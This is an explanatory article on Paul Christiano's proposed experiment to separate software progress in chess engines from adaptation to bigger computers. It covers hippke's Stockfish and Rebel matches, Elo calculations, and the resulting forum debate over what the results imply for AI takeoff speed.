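# Christiano's chess-engine question: how much algorithmic progress is adaptation to bigger computers?

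## The question Christiano asked and the experiment he proposed

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Engines have become far stronger over the past fifty years, partly because computers got faster and partly because programmers wrote better software. In July 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), asked how much of the software improvement would help on a computer of any size and how much was adaptation to bigger computers. His post on the web forum LessWrong, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), described an experiment to distinguish the two and offered prizes of up to $10,000 to people who ran it.

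### How an engine chooses a move

Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, divides an engine into three parts: one encodes the board and generates legal moves, one evaluates positions, and one searches. Evaluation gives a position a numerical score. The classic method counts material, with a pawn worth 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook around 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, then adjusts for factors such as king safety and piece mobility. To search, the engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on to some depth. It evaluates the resulting positions and works backward, assuming each side picks the move that is best for itself. Each position it examines is a node, and nodes per move is the usual measure of how much computing an engine uses.

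Much of the progress in chess software has come from searching fewer positions. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the size of an exhaustive search by that much. Alpha-beta search cuts the multiplier to about 6 without losing accuracy, provided the engine examines good moves early. Suppose the engine has found a move worth 3, then finds that the opponent's first reply to a second move holds that move to 2. It can drop the second move, since the remaining replies can't raise its value. Later methods risk some accuracy to search even less. With late move reductions, the engine searches less deeply into moves that looked poor in the previous round, which Regan estimates is enough to bring the multiplier under 2.

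The value of a software improvement can depend on the size of the computer, as some rough arithmetic with these multipliers shows. If an old engine has a multiplier of 6 and a new one has a multiplier of 2, then to look 5 plies ahead the old engine needs 6^5 = 7,776 nodes and the new one needs 2^5 = 32, which is 243 times fewer. At 10 plies the new engine needs 3^10, or about 59,000, times fewer. This overstates the new engine's advantage, because a search that skims some moves is weaker than a full search of the same nominal depth. Even so, a better way of searching helps more the deeper the engine can search, whereas a trick that only generates legal moves faster saves about the same fraction of the time at any depth.

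Two other components matter for the experiment. One is the hash table, which stores in memory the positions the engine has already evaluated. When a different order of moves leads to the same position, the engine looks up the stored value instead of searching again.

The other is NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that has been at or near the top for a decade, added it in August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the older evaluation used chess concepts that experts had coded by hand. NNUE is a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. A move usually changes only part of the network's calculation, so the engine can update it quickly on an ordinary processor. NNUE still roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, but the engine became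 stronger anyway. A node in Stockfish 12, the first release to use NNUE by default, therefore takes about twice as much computation as a node in the previous version, and anyone comparing node counts across engines has to correct for that.

### Elo ratings

The scale for playing strength is Elo, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the average score of a game between the players. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If the stronger player averages a score of s, the gap in Elo points is

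D = 400 log10(s/(1 − s)).

An even score (s = 0.5) gives a gap of zero, and a score of 76% gives about 200 points. We can check the formula against the Stockfish developers' first big test of NNUE. Over 60,000 games against the handwritten evaluation, the NNUE version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 24,193 + 13,632 = 37,825, so s = 0.6304, s/(1 − s) = 1.706, and D = 92.8. The developers reported 92.77. According to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the gap had widened to about 250 points by August 2023, when the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation.

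Human grandmasters start at an Elo rating of 2500, Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2882 in 2014, and engines are now rated well above 3000.

The formula gives unreliable estimates for lopsided matches. A score of 99% means a gap of about 800 points and a score of 99.9% about 1,200, so a handful of draws can move the estimate by hundreds of points. If one player wins every game, the formula gives no finite gap. This makes it hard to measure the gap between a 1990s engine and a modern one by playing them on the same machine. Christiano's experiment mostly avoids the problem by adjusting how much computing each side gets until the two are evenly matched.

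### Why one rate of progress is not enough

Christiano wanted to know how much future AI will improve if research effort grows enormously, particularly if AI systems do a large share of the research. How easily people have improved software in the past is some guide. Chess has an unusually long record and a clear, consistent measure of performance, though Christiano acknowledged that it is not the field most like future AI, and several commenters pressed him on this.

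He attributed the progress in that record to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to the bigger computers. He needed the first for his forecast, because if research effort rises sharply while the stock of computers stays about the same, improvements that help only on far larger machines aren't useful yet.

Public data already separate hardware from software reasonably well. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* draws on data from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware, so rating differences come from the programs. But a comparison on a single machine can't break the software gain down any further.

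Christiano measures an engine by how much compute it needs to reach a fixed level of play. The result depends on the level chosen, because programmers generally design newer engines to play far better than the old ones did, using far more compute. At a modern level of play, a new engine's advantage over an old one comes both from being better and from suiting modern amounts of compute, while at the old level it comes almost entirely from being better.

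### The two matches

R(E) is the compute the old engine needs to play at Elo level E, divided by the compute the new engine needs to play at that level. Christiano proposed measuring R(E) at two levels.

In the first match, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own day, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. This gives R at the old level of play, the old-level ratio, which is how many times less compute the new engine needs to match the old one as it originally ran. In the second match, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it plays equally well. This gives R at the modern level, the modern-level ratio.

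Christiano illustrated the idea with invented figures. Suppose the new engine can beat the old one with only 1% of the old hardware, and the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. Then:

- old-level ratio: 1 / 0.01 = 100
- modern-level ratio: 10,000 / 1 = 10,000
- adaptation: 10,000 / 100 = 100

In this example, the new software is 100 times more efficient even at the job the old engine was built for, and a further factor of 100 appears only at modern amounts of compute. Over the 25 years from 1995 to 2020, a factor of 100 means that software halved the compute requirement every 3.8 years, and a factor of 10,000 means it did so every 1.9 years. Both rates correctly describe the same history. Christiano expected the usual published rates to fall between the two, depending on the hardware people tested on.

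A quotient of 1 would mean no adaptation. The new software would save the same factor at both levels, which would remove the usual worry about where to measure. A quotient below 1 would mean that the newer ideas help most on small machines.

In the comments, Christiano described a fuller version of the experiment. It would measure both engines' speed in nodes per second on the old and new hardware, then plot each engine's Elo against nodes per move with the old and new amounts of memory. The four resulting curves would make it possible to calculate R at any Elo both engines reach, and to check whether the matches had sampled unrepresentative points.

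### Design choices

For the old engine, Christiano suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, on the hardware and time limits of that event. He wanted an engine whose makers had tried hard to use all the computing they had, and he didn't want to compare an expensive old machine with a cheap modern one. Fritz fits well because it won on a 90 MHz Pentium, a home-computer chip, while a prototype of IBM's Deep Blue came third, according to the Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship*. A LessWrong user took up the challenge within days, but *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports that Fritz versions from before 2001 lack the interface that today's testing tools require, so Rebel 6, another leading engine of the 1990s, took its place.

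The default for the modern side was the Stockfish version that won Season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, again on the competition's own hardware. For the match on the old hardware, Christiano wanted whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, even if that was a different program. Ideally, a team would still be working on engines for such small computers. He warned that the first match understates software progress to the extent that people have stopped doing that work.

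That warning seems to apply fairly strongly here. hippke says Stockfish's developers mostly test in games of about 30 seconds, at a few million nodes per move, and believes nobody optimizes for much less. Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium searched about 90,000 nodes per move. If the old-level ratio is too low for this reason, the quotient is too high, and the experiment can't distinguish ideas that only work at scale from a lack of optimization for small machines.

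Memory needs to be matched because of the hash table. A modern engine limited to the number of nodes a 1995 processor could search, but given a 2021 machine's memory, would have an advantage no 1995 programmer could have given it. Christiano was unsure how memory should grow when the old engine gets more compute. He suggested keeping the ratio of memory to compute fixed, and asked for a more realistic approach if anyone could think of one.

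He also preferred to leave out opening books (stored opening moves), endgame tables (stored perfect play for positions with few pieces) and learned heuristics if producing them took more compute than the old engine's makers had available. He wanted to measure what human research achieves, and crediting programmers with these aids would overstate it, because computers did much of the work. For example, researchers used a supercomputer to generate the 140 terabytes of tables that cover all positions of up to seven pieces. If an experimenter couldn't remove the aids, Christiano asked for an estimate of their effect. hippke puts the endgame tables at about 50 Elo and calls the influence of opening books small, so both are fairly minor.

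NNUE is a bigger problem because it is a learned heuristic. The winner of Season 20, which ended in early 2021, already used it, and Christiano said in the comments that he had been imagining a version of Stockfish from before NNUE was introduced. Using an earlier version solves only part of the problem, because the developers also tuned the handwritten evaluation by playing huge numbers of test games on a volunteer network called Fishtest. No programmer in 1995 had that much computing power available for tuning.

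Christiano thought a head-to-head contest could go wrong in many ways, so he asked for at least a check against a third engine. Ratings from games between closely related engines are known to be problematic. hippke notes that Stockfish 13 is 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, but 379 points ahead on a rating list that includes many different engines.

Christiano's remaining choices were mostly meant to keep the work manageable. He suggested sticking to consumer processors, where he hoped the uncertainty in comparing old and new machines would be around a factor of 2. He was willing to ignore thinking on the opponent's time, though its effect could also be as large as a factor of 2. If it was impractical to give the old engine enough compute to win, he would accept rough bounds from a few games to begin with.

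### The prizes

Christiano promised at least $1,000 within three months if anyone ran a plausible version of the experiment or pointed him to public information from which he could work out a similar number. The full $10,000 was for a clean version that he found convincing, run by someone open about their methods. Before paying it, he would probably hold a waiting period with a separate prize for replications and criticisms. He also offered $100 to $1,000 for desk research, such as finding a usable old engine or estimating how much people had invested in chess engines over the years. The investment estimate mattered for his original purpose because a rate of progress reveals little about the returns to research unless one also knows how fast the research effort was growing. He told readers that his decisions would be "completely unaccountable".

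Part of the experiment had already been done. Gwern linked to a 2020 post in which hippke had run a modern engine at the speeds of older computers, which is close to the first match. Christiano replied that he would probably offer Gwern $100 for the link and hippke $1,000 for the earlier work, and that he would probably have offered about $3,000 if the experiment had been new. For a larger prize, he wanted the other half of the experiment (an old engine on new hardware), the raw data with instructions good enough for someone else to reproduce the numbers, and more careful controls for memory and endgame tables. He would post a call for critiques before paying the rest. He wrote that someone could still earn the $10,000 by doing all of this, and that hippke could earn a large fraction of it.

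hippke supplied much of what was missing over the following weeks. Christiano answered the new post with thanks and requests for further numbers, but neither that exchange nor hippke's other comments on the forum mention any money changing hands, and there appears to be no public record of what Christiano finally paid. The forum's list of open bounties, Bird Concept and plex (2020), *Bounties & Prizes (active)*, still included the challenge four years later. That is weak evidence that it stayed open, since the list relies on whoever offers a bounty to change the label when it closes.

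## What the chess experiments measured

hippke had started on the question a year before Christiano asked it, by running one modern engine at slower and slower speeds. Two matches between old and new engines followed in July 2021.

### Stockfish 8 on slower computers

In August 2020 hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written good enough software for it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 480 special-purpose chess chips, and hippke wanted to know how small a computer would have been enough with modern software. Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with the handwritten evaluation, played about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines. At 68 MIPS (million instructions per second), it played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850. That is close to the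 70 MIPS of a 486 home computer from 1994.

The July 2021 revision, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, shows more of the working. On a public rating list, Stockfish 8 scored 3302 on an Athlon processor at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is 22.5 seconds per move, or 17.5 million nodes at 777,000 nodes per second. hippke then played the engine against a copy with half the compute, played that copy against one with a quarter, and so on through twelve halvings, subtracting each gap from the rating above it. These are some of the results:

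| Nodes per move | Elo | Elo lost in the latest halving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 17,476,400 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,200 | 3288 | 14 |
| 2,184,500 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,300 | 3205 | 35 |
| 273,100 | 3030 | 67 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings lowered the engine's rating by 97 points in total, and the last four lowered it by 899. Single steps are noisy because hippke played only 100 games at the highest compute levels, compared with 1,000 at lower ones. If half the games end in draws, a 100-game match has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. The overall trend is far larger than that. Another engine, Houdini 3, shows the same pattern less sharply. Its gain per doubling falls from 303 points at 2,000 nodes to 79 at 2 million.

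Historical data can hide this flattening. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The latter is close to the 70 points per doubling that chess programmers often quote, but five times what Stockfish 8 gained from its last doubling. Programs on bigger computers were usually newer too, so the 242 points include simultaneous software improvements. Computing power in the same data grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that would account for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually, leaving only 3.6 for software.

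To turn node counts into dates, hippke needed the speed of home computers in each year. The 2020 post used published MIPS figures, which overstate how well old chips run Stockfish. A Pentium 150 searches about 20 nodes per second for each MIPS, while a recent AMD Ryzen searches about 47. The revision used measured Stockfish speeds for processors costing under $1,000, ranging from 1,000 nodes per second on a 386 (1989) and 6,200 on a Pentium 75 (1995) to 71.5 million on an AMD 5950X (2021). With these speeds, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a 1997 computer instead of a 1994 one. Ordinary PC engines reached that level around 2006, so the overhang is about 10 years. hippke described the earlier estimate as "more like" 15 years, although the 2020 post said slightly more than 10.

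Ten years may be too short. By interpolation, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move to play at 2850. The Pentium 75 searches that many in 13 seconds, and even the 386 would search 180,000 at a classical tournament pace of three minutes per move. The revision dates each node count by what hardware could manage "in a usual tournament" without fixing a time per move, and the time chosen shifts the answer by years. hippke also warned that the match between nodes and years is off by a factor of a few for most dates, and that programmers could probably make Stockfish a few times faster on old chips.

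### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Slowing down one engine can't show how an old engine behaves on new hardware, so hippke first compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35). When Christiano asked for the reverse, hippke fixed Stockfish 3 at 10 million nodes per move and found that Stockfish 13 matched it with 375,000, or 27 times fewer (hippke rounded this to 30).

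By Christiano's definitions, a ratio of 32 at the modern level and 27 at the old level would mean almost no adaptation, because the first is only about 1.2 times the second.

But this is weak evidence. The reverse match had only ten games, and a tie over ten games is compatible with a true gap of 150 points either way, or roughly two doublings of compute. Eight years is also a short period, and by hippke's figures good consumer processors became only about 8 times faster in that time.

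The bigger problem is that the two matches were probably played at almost the same level. hippke tested only blitz games of 30 seconds or less. The laptop used for some of these tests searched 750,000 nodes per second, which is 375,000 nodes in half a second, and 32 times that is 12 million. So in both matches Stockfish 13 was probably searching a few hundred thousand nodes per move and Stockfish 3 around 10 million. Two measurements at the same level of play should agree whether or not there is adaptation to bigger computers.

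A later test by the Stockfish developers did vary the level of compute, and the ratio rose a lot with it. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it when Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and about 16 times as much when Stockfish 17 has six times longer. The 16 is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 14 was still behind with 8 times as much time, the largest handicap tested. Even so, this is much better evidence for adaptation than hippke's match is against it, because each comparison rests on tens of thousands of games and both versions use NNUE.

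The developers' node counts suggest one mechanism, because they show the newer search saving more nodes as it goes deeper. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 searches 7.5 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 10, 21 times as many at depth 30 and 338 times as many at depth 49. These aren't compute ratios in Christiano's sense, because equal nominal depth doesn't mean equal strength.

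### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

The longest time gap came from Rebel 6, the 1990s engine that hippke used in place of Fritz. In the first attempt, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which gives no finite rating gap. hippke then rented an 18-core server and ran 18 single-threaded games at a time, with 128 MB of memory for each engine. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games, all with White, and won none.

Rebel's 18 draws are worth 9 points and Stockfish scored the other 1,902, so the Elo gap is 400 log10(1,902/9) = 930. hippke reported 941 ± 63. Four more or four fewer draws would change the result by about 40 Elo. The games may also not be fully independent, because without opening books they all start from the same position, and single-threaded engines tend to repeat the same moves.

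hippke used this gap to divide 26 years of progress between hardware and software:

- Stockfish 13 on a 2020 PC: 3630
- Rebel on the same hardware: 3630 − 941 = 2689
- Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994: 2415
- hardware: 2689 − 2415 = 274 points, or 23% of the total of 1,215
- software: 941 points, or 77%

Hardware had accounted for a larger share in the Stockfish 3 test. With eight times more compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is 50% of its 379-point gap to Stockfish 13 on the independent rating list. hippke concluded that the percentage isn't fixed, with hardware accounting for about 50% of the improvement over ten years and about 22% over twenty-five. The calculation first counts what the old engine gains from new hardware, then attributes the remaining gap to software. Over longer periods, each further doubling of hardware adds less to the old engine's rating, while the software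 gap keeps growing.

The curve that hippke fitted is a double logarithm. In its simplest form,

Elo = a + b ln(log10 C),

where C is compute and a and b depend on the engine. Search trees grow exponentially with depth, so each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant amount of depth, and the outer logarithm makes each extra ply worth less than the one before. The gain per doubling shrinks toward zero but the total never stops rising, so the formula can't hold all the way to perfect play. It also bends too gently for Stockfish 8. Drawn through the two ends of the ladder, it gives about 2600 at 136,500 nodes, where Stockfish 8 scored 2977.

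The 23% figure is uncertain because hippke seems to have misjudged how much extra compute Rebel received. hippke estimated an increase of about 200 times, from 90,000 nodes per move on the Pentium to 17.5 million on the server. But the server games allowed 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, which averages 2.1 seconds per move. At 1.5 million nodes per second, that is only about 3.2 million nodes. The Pentium figure also looks far too low. Rebel's 2415 rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), SSDF games allow two hours for the first 40 moves. If the pace was the same in 1996, Rebel had three minutes per move. A 90 MHz Pentium runs Stockfish 8 at about 7,400 nodes per second, so three minutes is equivalent to about 1.3 million nodes.

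On these numbers, the server core was 200 times faster than the Pentium, but Rebel had about a ninetieth of the time, so it had only two to three times more compute in the match. A gain of 274 points is surprisingly large for that increase, though hippke, assuming 200 times the compute, wondered whether it was too small. Some of the gain probably comes from subtracting ratings on two different lists. The SSDF lowered all its computer ratings by 100 points in 2000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Lowering Rebel's 1996 rating to match raises the hardware share to 28%. Using the 3544 that hippke's original post gives for Stockfish 13, instead of 3630, lowers it to 17%. None of these versions measures what Rebel would gain from 26 years of hardware progress at an unchanged three minutes per move.

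An earlier experiment led its author to the opposite conclusion. In *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, bob, the programmer of the engine Crafty, ran a version from 1995–96 and a much later one on the same machines. Each played 30,000 games against a pool of other engines, and he repeated the whole test. The newer version was about 360 points stronger. By his estimate, hardware had become about 1,500 times faster over the same period, which is more than ten doublings, so hardware contributed more if each doubling is worth more than about 36 points. He was confident that it is, but he didn't measure the gain from hardware in this test. Crafty also wasn't the strongest engine at the end of the period, which lowers the estimate of the gain from software. He suspected that the old version would be less far behind if all the engines ran on a 90 MHz Pentium, which is Christiano's adaptation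 hypothesis.

### A rough estimate of the two ratios

hippke's figures allow a rough calculation of Christiano's ratios, though hippke did not make it. At face value, Rebel on the Pentium plays at 2415 with 90,000 nodes per move, and Stockfish 8 plays at 2439 with 17,100. That gives an old-level ratio of about 5. For a higher level of play, hippke matched Rebel at 16 million nodes per move with Stockfish 13 at 20,000, a ratio of 800. The quotient is about 150, which looks like an enormous amount of adaptation.

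Most of it disappears once the Pentium has its three minutes per move. The old-level ratio becomes 1.3 million divided by 17,100, or nearly 80, which cuts the quotient to about 10. The new ratio is in the same range as the 50-fold saving that Christiano later read off hippke's graphs for Fritz.

The change of Stockfish version could explain much or all of the remaining factor of 10. In Stockfish's own fast games, version 13 was between 360 and 440 points stronger than version 8, largely because of NNUE. On the Stockfish 8 ladder, gaining 400 points takes 3 times as much compute at the bottom and about 10 times as much at a few hundred thousand nodes. Differences between the engines in time per node matter less here than they might seem to, because hippke's "nodes" for Rebel are really a measure of time. The 16 million nodes represent 21 seconds on the laptop at Stockfish's speed, and the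 20,000 represent 0.026 seconds, so the factor of 800 is a ratio of running times on one machine.

The ratio of 800 applies at the level Rebel reaches on a modern laptop, which is far below the modern level of Stockfish 13 at full strength. To close the remaining gap of 941 points, Rebel would need about 11,000 times more compute if every doubling were worth 70 points. It would then think for more than six hours per move, compared with 2.1 seconds in the server match. The factor is about 700 at 100 points per doubling and over 400,000 at 50. Diminishing returns make the larger factors more plausible, so substantial adaptation over these 26 years seems likely, but its size is unknown.

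In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum thread about whether progress came from algorithms or hardware, a user cited a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish that predates NNUE. Both engines ran on one core of the same machine, and Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much time. Rebel, which is about a decade older than Fruit, needed only an 800-fold advantage to match a later Stockfish. These results are hard to reconcile unless the ratio an old engine needs to match a newer one rises steeply with compute, or one of the tests is wrong.

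### Memory, cores and inflated ratings

People on both forums objected that modern engines depend on having a lot of memory. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that large hash tables made adaptation "quite a large component" of progress. Christiano had the same worry about hippke's tests, which cut compute but kept memory at modern levels. hippke replied that the effect of memory is only a few Elo points.

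The Stockfish data mostly support hippke, at least for small searches. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, cutting the hash table from 64 MB to 8 MB lowers Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 11 points, and cutting it to 1 MB lowers it by 48. With four times as much thinking time, cutting the table from 256 MB to 1 MB lowers the rating by 95 points. A slow computer fills its table slowly, so an engine on a 1995 PC would lose little from having only a few megabytes. Memory matters more for an old design running on a fast machine.

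The objection to NNUE, Stockfish 13's neural network, is harder to dismiss. One commenter said it needs more memory than a 1997 machine had, and recommended Stockfish 11 instead. The network also depends on processor instructions that handle many numbers at once, which old chips lack. Stockfish 8 avoids both problems, so the ladder is more trustworthy on this point than any result involving Stockfish 13.

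Single-threaded matches also leave out adaptation to multiple processors. The AMD 5950X searches 71.5 million nodes per second using all its cores, about 11,500 times the speed of the Pentium 75. One core of hippke's server was only about 240 times faster than the Pentium 75. The rest of the gain is available only to software that can divide a search among processors, which hippke said almost no engine did well before about 1996. Stockfish does it well. In one test, it gained 179 points from using eight threads, compared with 218 from giving a single thread eight times as long to search.

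The Stockfish 8 ladder comes from self-play, so it may be inflated in the same way as the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13. If it exaggerates the Elo losses, Stockfish 8 at 17,100 nodes is stronger than 2439 Elo, and the old-level ratio is higher than 80. This inflation affects compute ratios less than Elo splits, provided the experimenter directly finds the amount of compute at which the engines are equally strong instead of inferring it from a ladder.

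hippke's own forecast suffered from the same inflation. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, before running the matches, hippke predicted that software would explain about 70% of the progress over 25 years and hardware 30%. The software side was a 700-point gain for Stockfish over eight years, which another commenter pointed out was an overestimate from self-play. For hardware, hippke wrote that compute had grown about 400-fold, "yielding +375 ELO" at 70 points per doubling. But 375 points at that rate is 5.4 doublings, or a factor of about 41, so the 400 is probably a slip for 40. A real 400-fold increase would have given 605 points and a software share of only 54%. When hippke later compared actual processors over almost the same eight years, the factor was 8.

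Several parts of Christiano's design have no published results. No one gave a 1990s engine enough compute to equal a modern engine on modern hardware, so the modern-level ratio has not been measured directly. hippke never fully wrote up the graphs for Fritz, which used Stockfish 8, and the experiments did not include the Season 20 champion on its competition hardware. hippke also didn't limit the new engine to a 1990s machine's memory, check the head-to-head matches against a third engine, or look for a modern program built for very small computers. The four curves that Christiano suggested in the comments would have filled most of these gaps.

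## What the chess results imply for the speed of AI takeoff

In December 2021, Christiano used hippke's curves in an argument about AI forecasting in the comments on AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reprints much of the argument. Christiano compared Fritz with Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, because he wanted to count only the compute an engine uses while playing.

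Christiano estimated that a team with the newer software could have won the 1995 championship on about 50 times less compute. With modern hardware and the old software, the team could have won while spending "way more than 1000x less". He concluded that on this measure software progress was several times less important than hardware progress, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

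"Several times" is a little strong if we count doublings. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is 10. The processor speeds hippke measured rose about 11,500-fold between 1995 and 2021, which is 13.5 doublings, or 2.4 times the 5.6 from software.

The figure of 50 may be too low. Christiano thought the championship's time limits were similar to what Stockfish's developers call a short time control, which is 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. That seems far too fast for a world championship. If he assumed too little thinking time for Fritz, he made the same mistake that cut Rebel's old-level ratio from nearly 80 to 5.

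Christiano then asked how much hardware and software each help to reach the 2015 level of play. By this measure, software looks far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

### A project with 20 years of software in hand

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to very large, and people disagree about how fast it will be. In the fastest scenarios, one project makes a series of software discoveries and pulls far ahead before anyone has had time to build many more computers. Christiano thought the first comparison was the relevant one for takeoff speed. If a chess project had come back in time with 20 years of software progress, he wrote, it could have spent 50 times less on compute than the leader. It would still have had 1995 hardware, so it couldn't have benefited from software improvements that help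 only on modern machines. AI systems that did 20 years of software research in one year would be in roughly the same position.

This seems right as far as it goes, but a 50-fold saving is a large advantage because the project could instead spend as much as everyone else and play better. On hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 is rated 2439 at 17,100 nodes per move, about the level of Rebel on a 1990s PC. With 50 times more compute, it is rated roughly 3170. That gap of about 730 points implies a score of over 98% against the old leader. Even if self-play has inflated the gap to twice its true size, the score would be about 89%.

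The old leader also could not catch up by buying 50 times more hardware. The hardware ratio between old and new engines appears to rise with the level of play, and the leader would now have to match a rating of 3170 instead of 2439. So the factor of 50 measures how much less hardware the project would need to match the old leader, and understates how much more its rivals would need to match the project.

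Christiano added that the ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue, which he called another reasonable analogy. hippke's figures support him. Stockfish 8 needs one 1997 home computer to reach Kasparov's level, so if each of Deep Blue's 480 chips was worth at least one home processor, the ratio is at least 480. It would be higher if Deep Blue was weaker than Kasparov, which is possible. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning the match doesn't show that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

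IBM ran 1990s software on an enormous amount of compute for its day, and better software saves the most at that scale. The leading AI developers also spend far more on computers than almost anyone else, so they look more like IBM than like the makers of Fritz. That makes the figure of 50 weaker evidence that takeoff will be slow.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the time travelers would bring back software that programmers had tuned with millions of test games on later computers. Researchers in a boom on fixed hardware would have to make the same discoveries without those computers.

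### Who gets the credit for adaptation

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky attacked a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, on when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with current methods, then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past and didn't believe the result. It seemed to him to mean that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, so that people could reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute. They should also be able to play professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

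In Christiano's terms, Yudkowsky was asking for a modern-level ratio, and the halving time might still fairly describe the old-level ratio. Most of the debate in the comments was about how to divide up the difference between the two ratios.

Carl Shulman, whose discussion with Christiano had prompted the original chess question, attributed most of the progress to hardware. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labor going into AI by only a few. Bigger computers also lead to better software, because researchers can use them to run more experiments, tune a chess engine's evaluation and try methods that would be useless on a small machine. Shulman counted these software gains as a result of hardware growth, and cited the chess experiments among his evidence that hardware had contributed more.

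Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this fails some obvious tests. Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, and whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that followed scripted patterns, could compete with the language model GPT-3 at any scale. Kosoy also pointed out that holding labor constant doesn't hold algorithms constant, since a constant research staff keeps finding new ones.

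Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, tried to reconcile the two positions. In Xu's model, every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", beyond which extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns. A new algorithm does only somewhat better than an old one within the small range of compute that the old one can use well. Xu guessed that AlphaGo's methods might be worth about a factor of 10 there, but admitted having no idea if this was true. New algorithms help mainly because their performance keeps improving with compute after the old ones have flattened out. Xu therefore credited software with the gain in efficiency and hardware with the performance that comes from being able to use more compute.

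Part of the disagreement is over whether to credit hardware or software for the same measured gains. In Christiano's invented example, the old-level ratio is 100 and the modern-level ratio is 10,000. Xu and Shulman would credit the extra factor of 100 to hardware. Someone who thinks like Kosoy could credit it to software, since no affordable computer would have produced it without the new algorithms.

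They lead to different forecasts only if the supply of new algorithms is uncertain. Kosoy saw this and restated Xu's model as the claim that people always find a good algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available. Kosoy found it suspicious that performance should follow one smooth curve across very different algorithms. Chess offers some support for Xu, because programmers kept finding ways to use faster machines for decades. But it can't show that researchers would do the same in a field where nobody yet knows what the next method looks like.

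Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that hardware's rapid growth showed that hardware was the main driver of progress. A fixed chess program turns exponentially growing compute into ever smaller gains in Elo, and if other tasks are like this, cheap compute may not achieve much by itself. When Shulman answered that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, Steiner asked for examples. Steiner wrote that modern Stockfish beats historical engines on equal resources until you go back to machines with too little memory to load it. Steiner accepted that software adapts to hardware, but thought advances in software could still change the compute needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and were much less predictable than advances in hardware.

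Christiano posted the Fritz comparison in reply. It supports Steiner's narrow point, since Stockfish 8 needs far less compute than Fritz even to play at Fritz's level. But the gain, a factor of 50, is only 1.7 orders of magnitude and took about 20 years. Chess has had no jump close to 20 orders of magnitude. That is either evidence that such jumps are rare or a reason to look at other fields.

### A formula in which software overtakes hardware

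Steiner then suggested a toy model based on the shape of hippke's curves. Leaving out all constants,

Elo = log(log C) + t,

where C is compute and t is time. The first term is the contribution of hardware and the second is steady progress in software. If compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then log C = t and Elo = log t + t. The rate of improvement is

dElo/dt = 1/t + 1.

At t = 0.1, hardware adds 10 points per unit of time and software adds 1. The two rates are equal at t = 1, and by t = 10 hardware adds only 0.1. The main source of progress therefore shifts from hardware to software, so a study of one period would give the wrong answer for another. Steiner warned against reading too much into this, since other problems may scale differently.

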